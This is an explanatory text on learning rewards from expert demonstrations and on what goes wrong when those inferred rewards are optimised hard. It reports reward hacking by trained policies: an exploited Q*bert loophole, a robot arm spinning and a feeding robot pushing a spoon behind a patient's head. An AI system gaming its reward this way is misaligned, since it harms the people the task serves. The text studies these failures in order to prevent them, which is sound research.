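A machine can also remain uncertain, as Evans and colleagues' algorithm does when it keeps several explanations of the same path, but some assumption must first exclude the absurd explanations. If the machine gives a reward and its exact opposite equal probability, every action has an expected reward of zero, and the machine has no basis for choosing one over another.

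Uncertainty about which of the remaining explanations is true can lead a machine to be sensibly cautious. Suppose it has narrowed the ambulance driver's penalty for a crossing to either 2, if the driver judges the danger correctly, or 0.8, if the driver overestimates it. Taking B would be worse than taking A by 1 in the first case and better by 0.2 in the second. The machine should take A, as the driver does, unless the probability that the driver overestimates the danger is more than five in six. Showing the driver the accident figures might settle the question, if we trust the choice the driver then makes.

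## When can a policy do better than the experts it learned from?

Some classical methods aim only to match the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, guarantees a policy about as good as the expert's by matching the expert's feature totals. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that this guarantee works in both directions:

|value of the policy − value of the expert| ≤ ε,

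where ε is the chosen tolerance. The machine does almost as well as a good expert, but also almost as badly as a poor one.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire's own method can beat the expert if somebody knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. Nobody needs to know how large the weights are. With every feature written so that more is better, the method treats the problem as a game. The machine picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The value of the game is

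v* = max over policies, min over weights w, of [w·(policy's feature totals) − w·(expert's feature totals)],

and the guarantee becomes one-sided:

value of the policy ≥ value of the expert + v* − ε.

The game value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. To find the policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights and trains the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies it trained. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

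The ambulance driver from earlier sections averages 10 minutes and 0.135 risky crossings a trip when the two pairs of routes come up equally often. Suppose we know only that delays and risky crossings are both bad. A policy that never takes the slow route C, and takes the quick but risky route B on 9 per cent of the trips where it is available, saves an average of 0.09 minutes and 0.09 crossings a trip compared with the driver. It is therefore better whatever the weights are, and v* is 0.09. This argument fails if the driver might like risky crossings. Syed and Schapire show that when the signs are unknown, v* drops to zero and their method also only matches the expert.

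Syed and Schapire tested their method on a simulated three-lane motorway, with features that made speed good and collisions and leaving the road bad. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's method produced a policy that matched that rate, while Syed and Schapire's produced one that drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The policy their method learned from this expert drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and hit nothing, which was a failure by the expert's own standard. The method produced the same behaviour with no expert at all, so the improvement apparently came from what the researchers already knew about which features were good and which were bad.

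### Poor execution and misread aims

A policy can safely improve on an expert who has a good aim but carries it out imperfectly, because it only has to do what the expert was already trying to do. If the observer has misread the aim, a higher inferred reward is no evidence of improvement. A policy that never takes route C does what the ambulance driver meant to do if the driver's occasional choices of C were slips, but it makes the service worse if the driver had a good reason that the records leave out, such as a patient with a spinal injury who needed a smoother road.

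Repeated demonstrations can help a policy outperform the experts, because their slips tend to vary between attempts while their aim stays the same. Repetition can't remove a consistent bias, since that also stays the same. A good example is a model helicopter that learned aerobatics at Stanford.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues first tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The reward in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006) had 24 features, such as the squared error in position and the squared change in the controls. The researchers used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to find the weights from a pilot's flight, but the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. So they adjusted the weights by hand, changing those for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's.

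Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly. The pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so. Their algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one intended path, flown slightly too fast in some places and too slowly in others. It alternates between aligning the demonstrations in time and re-estimating the intended path. Simply averaging the demonstrations wouldn't work, because the result may be a path that no helicopter can fly. The researchers also added what they knew about good flying, such as that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

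The reward then penalised any deviation from the inferred path. The exact form of the penalty mattered little, probably because the helicopter could follow the path almost exactly. The researchers had repeatedly failed with hand-designed paths for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail down like an upside-down pendulum. The inferred path worked on the first attempt.

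*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, reports that a helicopter flown by a learned controller outperformed the expert pilot's demonstrations in all cases, and the pilot agreed that it flew better. He was only one pilot, and he was working with the team, but he knew what he had been trying to do. The helicopter's average distance from its target path during an airshow also fell from 3.29 to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from its own flights. The pilot's opinion is better evidence than this measurement, because the algorithm had chosen the path and the path could have been wrong. The method was also fairly safe, because the reward fell as the helicopter moved away from the path, so optimisation kept it close to what the pilot had intended.

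### Learning from ranked demonstrations

For many tasks there is no single path to infer. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a different source of information, which is a ranking of the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, works like this:

1. Somebody ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
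2. The algorithm draws thousands of pairs of short clips, each pair with one clip from a worse demonstration and one from a better one.
3. It trains a neural network to give every state a reward, so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise that reward.

The third step uses the formula

P(clip j is better than clip i) = exp(total reward of j) / (exp(total reward of i) + exp(total reward of j)),

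and adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible. This is the two-option softmax again, but now it describes the person who ranks and not the person who acts. A demonstrator's mistakes can therefore lower the rank of a recording, where most earlier methods would have treated them as preferences or noise. The ranking also rules out the reward of zero everywhere, since that would make all the recordings equally good.

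The reward can then go beyond the demonstrations. If better recordings of the game Space Invaders have fewer aliens left on the screen, the network can learn to predict a higher reward for each missing alien. Of the screens Brown and colleagues checked, the one with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and all the player's barriers intact, which no demonstration had achieved.

Brown and colleagues made most of their demonstrations with partly trained programs, so they could choose how bad the demonstrations were. They first tried three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. For the two-legged "half-cheetah", the best of the nine worst demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and the T-REX policy covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, the T-REX policy covered 143.4. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. When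 the demonstrations showed only crawling, the half-cheetah learned to crawl faster but not to run. On the four-legged ant, the T-REX policy covered only 7.3, while a fairly good demonstration covered 54.6.

They then tried eight Atari games, with 12 recordings of each. In the main experiment they ranked the recordings by the true score but hid the on-screen score from the network. In a second experiment, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of recordings and picked the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows the best recording's score, the average score of the policy learned from each ranking, and how often the workers agreed with the true score.

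| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by workers | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

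T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when it learned from the true ranking, and in five when it learned from the workers' ranking. These results come from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score, which a real user wouldn't have. Accurate rankings didn't guarantee success. The workers ranked the Hero demonstrations more accurately than the Beam Rider ones, but T-REX failed completely on Hero with both rankings.

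Sometimes the recordings can be ranked without anyone judging them. For the robots, Brown and colleagues also ordered the recordings by when the learning program had made them, assuming that later ones were better. In most cases this worked about as well as the true ranking.

T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices playing five games, again ranked by score. It beat the best novice on Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both of these games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals.

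All these games use the score to measure performance, but it isn't always clear what a high score means. On Q*bert, the inferred reward predicted the true score badly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had found a way to keep scoring by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. When a reward that predicts scores badly still leads to a high score, the result is lucky, and optimising such a reward harder can just as easily go wrong. Outside games there is often no score to rank by. In medicine, for example, it is much less obvious who or what should rank the doctors' decisions.

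### Making the ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, explain that rankings are so informative because they show how the lesser options compare, while an optimal demonstration shows which option is best but may reveal nothing about whether the second-best is any better than the worst. In an idealised calculation with randomly chosen comparisons, each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven would rule out about 99 per cent.

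Their method, D-REX, generates a ranking automatically. It first trains a behaviour clone on the demonstrations. It then makes the clone worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, and records its behaviour at several noise levels. It ranks recordings with less noise above those with more, and passes them to T-REX. This assumes that the demonstrators are better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse. In their tests, the second assumption held closely, at least on average.

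The inferred reward is high for behaviour that disappears as the noise increases and low for behaviour that becomes more common. D-REX was given one demonstration for each of two robots and ten for each of seven Atari games, all from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The half-cheetah's true reward rose from 188 to 973, and the score on Breakout rose from 59 to 95. The score on Q*bert rose from 850 to 22,544 because the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, D-REX scored −9.5, though the demonstrations averaged 3.7. As with T-REX, these figures come from the best of three runs.

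Adding noise can't reveal a consistent bias. If the ambulance driver overestimates the danger of crossings, the clone avoids them as much as the driver does, and noise makes it use them more often. D-REX would correctly learn that crossings are bad, but it would also learn to exaggerate how bad they are.

### How accurate does the reward have to be?

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrations. It assumes that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. With J for the discounted total of the true reward, the condition is

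J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − β).

The left side is how far, on average, the demonstrators fall short of the best possible policy. On the right, ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the inferred reward across all states, and β is the discount factor. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference on any feature between the feature totals of the best possible policy and those of the learned policy.

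The right side is an upper limit on the learned policy's regret. An error of at most ‖ε‖ at every step adds up to at most ‖ε‖/(1 − β) over time. In the worst case, the inferred reward undervalues the best policy and overvalues the learned policy, each by that much, which gives the factor of 2. If the learned policy's regret is smaller than the demonstrators' shortfall, it must do better than they did.

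Brown and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can keep ε_Φ small if the inferred reward is exactly right. If the reward is wrong, ε_Φ can be large even when a policy maximises the inferred reward perfectly, because that policy may behave very differently from the truly best policy.

Suppose β is 0.99, so that 2/(1 − β) is 200, and the best policy collects 80 in total, or about 0.8 a step. A poor demonstrator who collects 40 falls short by 40. If ε_Φ is 10, the learned policy is certain to do better than this demonstrator as long as the inferred reward is off by less than 0.15 in every state. That seems achievable, at least in a small problem. An expert who collects 78 falls short by only 2. If ε_Φ is still 10, the learned policy is not guaranteed to do better than this expert, however accurate the inferred reward is. Even if ε_Φ were zero, the guarantee would require the reward to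 be accurate to within 0.01 in every state, including those that no demonstrator visited.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may beat an excellent expert without meeting it, and nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. Still, it suggests that results from deliberately bad demonstrators are a poor guide to what will happen with surgeons or pilots, whom we call experts because they don't fall far short of optimal. Syed and Schapire's method is safer with a near-optimal expert, because its v* is close to zero and it does about as well as the expert, provided the signs are right. T-REX and D-REX have no such guarantee, as their results on Hero and Pong show.

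### Fund managers

Few studies have inferred a reward from working professionals and then tried to outperform them. Halperin, Liu and Zhang (2022), three researchers at the investment company Fidelity, did this with the managers of 18 mutual funds in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Asset Allocation Recommendations*. They didn't want to assume that the managers traded optimally, partly because the inferred reward might then reflect the managers' psychological biases. They therefore used a version of T-REX and ranked the funds by their total return in 2017 and 2018.

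With so little data, they gave the reward only four adjustable numbers. The reward sets a target for the fund's value, a mix of a stock index and the fund's own value growing at some rate. It penalises the squared distance from this target, large trades, and any mismatch between the fund's net purchases and the cash available. The four numbers are the index's share of the target, the growth rate, and the sizes of the last two penalties. On test data for the six funds that measured themselves against the S&P 500, the fitted reward gave the correct ranking in 83 per cent of comparisons.

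For those six funds, the index's share of the target came out at 0.95. Halperin and colleagues take this to mean that the managers were trying to track the index closely. They may be right, but the ranking used returns, so the number describes what went with higher returns in those two years, which need not be what any manager wanted. The squared penalty also treats beating the target as no better than falling short of it by the same amount, which is an odd preference for a fund manager.

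A second algorithm then optimised the reward while keeping the policy close to one fitted to the managers' past trades. This algorithm comes from *G-Learner and GIRL* (2020), which also warns that noisy data can make a reward very difficult to infer. The managers still chose the individual shares, and the policy changed only how much money went into each of 11 industry sectors.

In a simulation of 2019 that started from the funds' real holdings, the policy earned more than 16 of the 18 managers. But the test covered only one year, and Halperin and colleagues suggest that a change in the market may have helped the policy with the S&P 500 funds. After about seven months, its results began to diverge from those on the training data, and Halperin and colleagues recommend retraining when that happens. They also say that anyone using the method in practice should control for trading costs and the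 effect of large trades on prices, either of which could reduce the gains.

The policy was better by return, the measure the researchers had used to rank the funds. Managers and their clients also care about risk, and a policy can earn more in a good year just by taking more risk. Halperin and colleagues note that they could have ranked the funds by risk-adjusted return. That might have produced a different reward and different advice. Unlike the helicopter team, which asked its pilot, they don't report asking any of the managers whether the recommended allocations were better than their own.

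## What goes wrong when the inferred reward is optimised hard?

Experts mostly avoid bad situations, so their records contain little evidence of how bad those situations are. An optimiser is most likely to find an inferred reward that is too high in these situations.

Suppose the ambulance driver from earlier sections could also take route D, which has no risky crossings and takes only 4 minutes because it cuts through a schoolyard. No driver has ever done this. The inferred reward gives the correct score for every route in the records, but it has no term for schoolyards. With the inferred weights of 0.5 for a minute and 2 for a crossing, D scores −2, while the usual route A scores −5. If driving through a schoolyard deserves a penalty of 10, the true reward of D is −12. A policy that maximises the inferred reward always takes D, even though D is worse than A by the equivalent of a 14-minute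 delay.

Training reaches D gradually. Suppose it starts from an imitation of the driver that takes route A on 73 per cent of trips, the slow route C on 27 per cent, and D by accident on one trip in 10,000. In each round, a simple training rule multiplies each route's probability by exp(the route's inferred reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Rounds of training | Trips on D | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
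|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −5.27 | −5.27 |
| 1 | 0.2% | −5.11 | −5.14 |
| 2 | 5% | −4.90 | −5.40 |
| 3 | 52% | −3.44 | −8.66 |
| 4 | 96% | −2.13 | −11.70 |

The first round is a real improvement, because the policy takes C less often. But each round also multiplies the odds of taking D over A by about 20. After two rounds the policy is worse than the driver, even though its inferred reward keeps rising.

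### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward includes only some of the things people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as speed and children's safety. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase together. A machine then maximises a stand-in for the true reward, called a proxy, which leaves out at least one attribute.

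If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the inferred reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the true reward is certain to fall below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more, than the one before. The result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm.

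Their example is a website whose ranking of content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. With invented starting values of 1 for each of the first two attributes and 7 for each of the others, the total is 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The loss is modest only because this example doesn't let the omitted attributes go below zero.

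The theorem matters for an inferred reward only if the omitted attribute competes with something the reward includes. Children's safety, unlike the colour of the ambulance, competes with speed, because the schoolyard is what makes route D quick. Expert records also make some omissions more likely. If every driver obeys a rule on every trip, the records show no variation in whether drivers obey it. A researcher choosing features from those records could easily miss the rule, even though the rules experts never break may well be the ones they care about most.

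A reward can also go wrong by treating a step towards a goal as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward for being at an intermediate step, an agent that stays there forever can average M/20, more than it would by going on to the goal. Inferred rewards are vulnerable to this confusion because, as the courier's depot showed, behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the reward for being somewhere from the value of what comes next.

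### What counts as reward hacking?

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, but they disagree about where it begins. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of one reward under policy π, and J₂(π) for that of another. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

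J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Almost no useful proxy passes this test. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 under the inferred reward, and 10, 2 and 0 under the true one. Both rewards rank the routes in the same order, but they rank some policies differently. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst routes averages 5 under either reward. Always taking the middle route earns 9 under the inferred reward and 2 under the true one, so it beats the coin toss only under the inferred reward.

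Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies can be random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The argument for policies that may toss a coin once at the start uses mixtures of two policies, one that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. By each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture. If the two rewards give different mixtures for some policy, a mixture halfway between them is better than that policy by one reward and worse by the other, so the rewards are hackable. If they give the same mixture for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

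More proxy rewards are safe to optimise when the set of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is safe, because the robot can never raise its proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only one room, such as the attic, is unsafe because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more.

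Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before anyone relies on it. They also admit that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It includes policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change. Two rewards can also be hackable without any hacking taking place. They describe work by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, sometimes with a sudden collapse in the true reward.

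*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition of reward hacking should require a reasonable proxy and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as one that imitates the experts. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

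This definition seems more useful for rewards inferred from experts, because it counts optimisation as hacking only when it leaves us worse off than copying the experts. Always taking route D is reward hacking in this sense. A policy that has been optimised past its peak performance but still beats the experts is overoptimised, but it is not reward hacking.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

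Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the rise and fall geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies that never act at random.

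In this picture, a reward is a direction, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn and follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and each turn leaves it pointing less directly along the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a fall less likely.

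The true reward can be expected to rise at first only if optimisation starts well inside the solid, as it does for Karwowski and colleagues, who start from a policy that acts at random. A policy that imitates consistent experts starts close to a corner, where the path soon hits a face, so the true reward may rise little before it begins to fall.

They measured how often the fall occurs in small simulated environments, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated problems. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. Proxies further from the true reward led to larger falls, and the effect was weaker for short-sighted agents. The number of states made no significant difference. In follow-up tests on randomly generated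 problems, the average fall was only 2 to 3 per cent of the gap between the worst and the best policy. The effect is therefore common but usually mild for random rewards. The experiments don't measure how often it happens with rewards inferred from experts, where the errors aren't random.

The best-known measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

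One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true reward closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to higher true rewards. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

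Random noise can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so more optimisation still helps. Because the true reward fell instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either a more harmful kind of noise or something other than noise was responsible. Route D is an example of the latter, since its error comes from a missing feature.

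Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. The largest attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the original policy. The data reveal nothing about answers that appear in no comparison, so at best one can pick the best of the answers that do. The best of M normally distributed values grows only with the square root of log M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. Letting the policy diverge by more than about log M adds nothing to the attainable gain and risks overoptimisation.

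In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Aouad and colleagues also cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But in both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the "true" reward is another network's output, and people might judge the answers differently.

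### Rewards that pass their tests and still fail

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, compares overoptimisation to overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data and then does badly on new data. Testing on data held back from training, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't work for overoptimisation, because the held-back data come from the same situations as the training data, while the optimised policy leads to different ones.

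In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how badly optimising an inferred reward can fail. They simulated one robot arm reaching for a target, another feeding a patient with a spoon, and a third scratching a patient's itch. They recorded an expert policy with random actions replacing none, some or all of its own, and compared the recordings by their true reward. They then trained a network to infer a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the inferred reward.

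In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

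The learned rewards ranked new pairs of recordings correctly more than 90% of the time. Yet each of them scored a bad policy higher than a good one, so better training of the policy wouldn't have helped.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and a spinning arm moves far faster than anything recorded. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth, then kept going until it was behind the head. Nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front, where moving forward always brought the spoon closer, so the network learned to reward forward movement rather than closeness to the mouth.

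Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Irrelevant features.** The true reward for reaching doesn't depend on the arm's joint angles or speeds. Hiding these features from the network improved the policy drastically. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the network needed.
- **Noisy preferences.** They simulated a person who chose by softmax, one who gave less weight to earlier events, one who skipped pairs of poor recordings, and one who answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the policies got much worse. The softmax person mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs.
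- **Missing information.** In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, its policy earned 126.1 and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the network couldn't see the food, the policy earned −120.8 and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward earned 128.9 without seeing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

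Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards. In the recorded situations from the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the optimised policies reached, it was further from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130). The pattern was the same with a larger network.

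Scratching was the hardest task. Neither more data, a larger network nor perfect preferences produced a policy that could do it, but performance rose sharply once the network received a feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched properly. In a fifth task, where a simulated half-cheetah had to run, the learned reward was misleading only with the smallest set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

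These rewards were learned from comparisons, but some of the causes apply equally to demonstrations. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) describe an agent carrying a glass of water to a goal, an example that is easy to imagine with experts. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and the learned reward may favour standing still anywhere. In their tests, which also used comparisons, a standard method often learned the wrong goal in some training runs and the right one in others.

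Demonstrations are riskier than Tien's recordings in one way, because good experts fail far less often than a policy with random actions mixed in. But most inverse reinforcement learning has a protection that Tien's method lacked. Maximum-entropy and adversarial methods keep comparing the current policy with the experts while they learn the reward. If an arm started spinning, its behaviour would differ from the experts', so the algorithm would lower the reward for spinning. Similarly, if route D had been on the map during training and the reward had included a term for schoolyards, the algorithm would have lowered that term until the policy stopped taking D.

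This protection requires the right features and a training environment that contains the tempting options. It also lasts only as long as the learning does, so anyone who optimises a finished reward in a new environment is in the same position as Tien and colleagues.

### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual reinforcement-learning method for language models, which adjusts a policy in small steps to raise its expected reward. In the simplest version of their model, each possible output has a score that determines its probability through a softmax, and that score changes at the rate

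(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Training makes a policy less likely to produce an output whose reward is below the policy's average, and how far below rarely matters. For example, if an ambulance route across a ploughed field has a true reward of −50 and an inferred reward of −20, a policy that averages −5 will avoid the route under either reward.

An error also matters little if the policy rarely produces the output it affects. This is encouraging for a policy that starts by imitating experts, because the worst errors are likely to concern things experts don't do. In the ambulance example, the training rule increased the odds of D by the same factor every round. Policy gradient would scale the increase by D's probability, which starts at one in 10,000, so the policy would take far longer to shift to D. But the guarantee from Shang and colleagues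 weakens quickly with training, because it covers a longer period only if the output's starting probability is exponentially smaller.

Some errors in the proxy even help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, policy gradient first moves nearly all the probability to it and then gets stuck, because the gradient towards any other output is almost zero. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large.

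A reward inferred from experts is unlikely to contain this helpful error, since inference tends to give high rewards to whatever the experts usually do. When the option with the highest proxy reward is terrible, as D is, a policy that gets stuck on route A is also safer than one that goes on to discover D.

The proofs assume a simple policy, a single prompt and exact calculation of every step. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models. They adjusted the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would lead to good policies, but its correlation with the true gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

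## How can the optimisation be kept within what the reward supports?

An inferred reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in the records, so most remedies limit how far optimisation can take a policy away from it. The simplest subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually an imitation of the experts. Developers of language models do this routinely. For a single choice, such as the ambulance driver's choice of route, the policy then maximises

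expected inferred reward − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each option a probability proportional to

(its reference probability) × exp(its inferred reward / λ).

The training rule in the previous section, which multiplied each route's probability by exp(its inferred reward) in every round, produces exactly these policies. Stopping after one round gives the policy for λ = 1, and stopping after two gives the policy for λ = ½. With λ = 1, the policy does slightly better than the driver (−5.14 against −5.27 in true reward), but with λ = ½ it takes route D, the shortcut through the schoolyard, often enough to do worse.

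Always taking route A would score −5, but no value of λ gets above about −5.13. A penalty strong enough to keep D rare also preserves much of the driver's habit of taking the slow route C.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan explain why such penalties can work and argue for a different one. They assume that the inferred reward has a correlation of r with the true reward, across everything the reference policy does. They then prove that, for any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

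gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in inferred reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation. It is the average of

(frequency under the new policy) / (frequency under the reference policy) − 1

over everything the new policy does.

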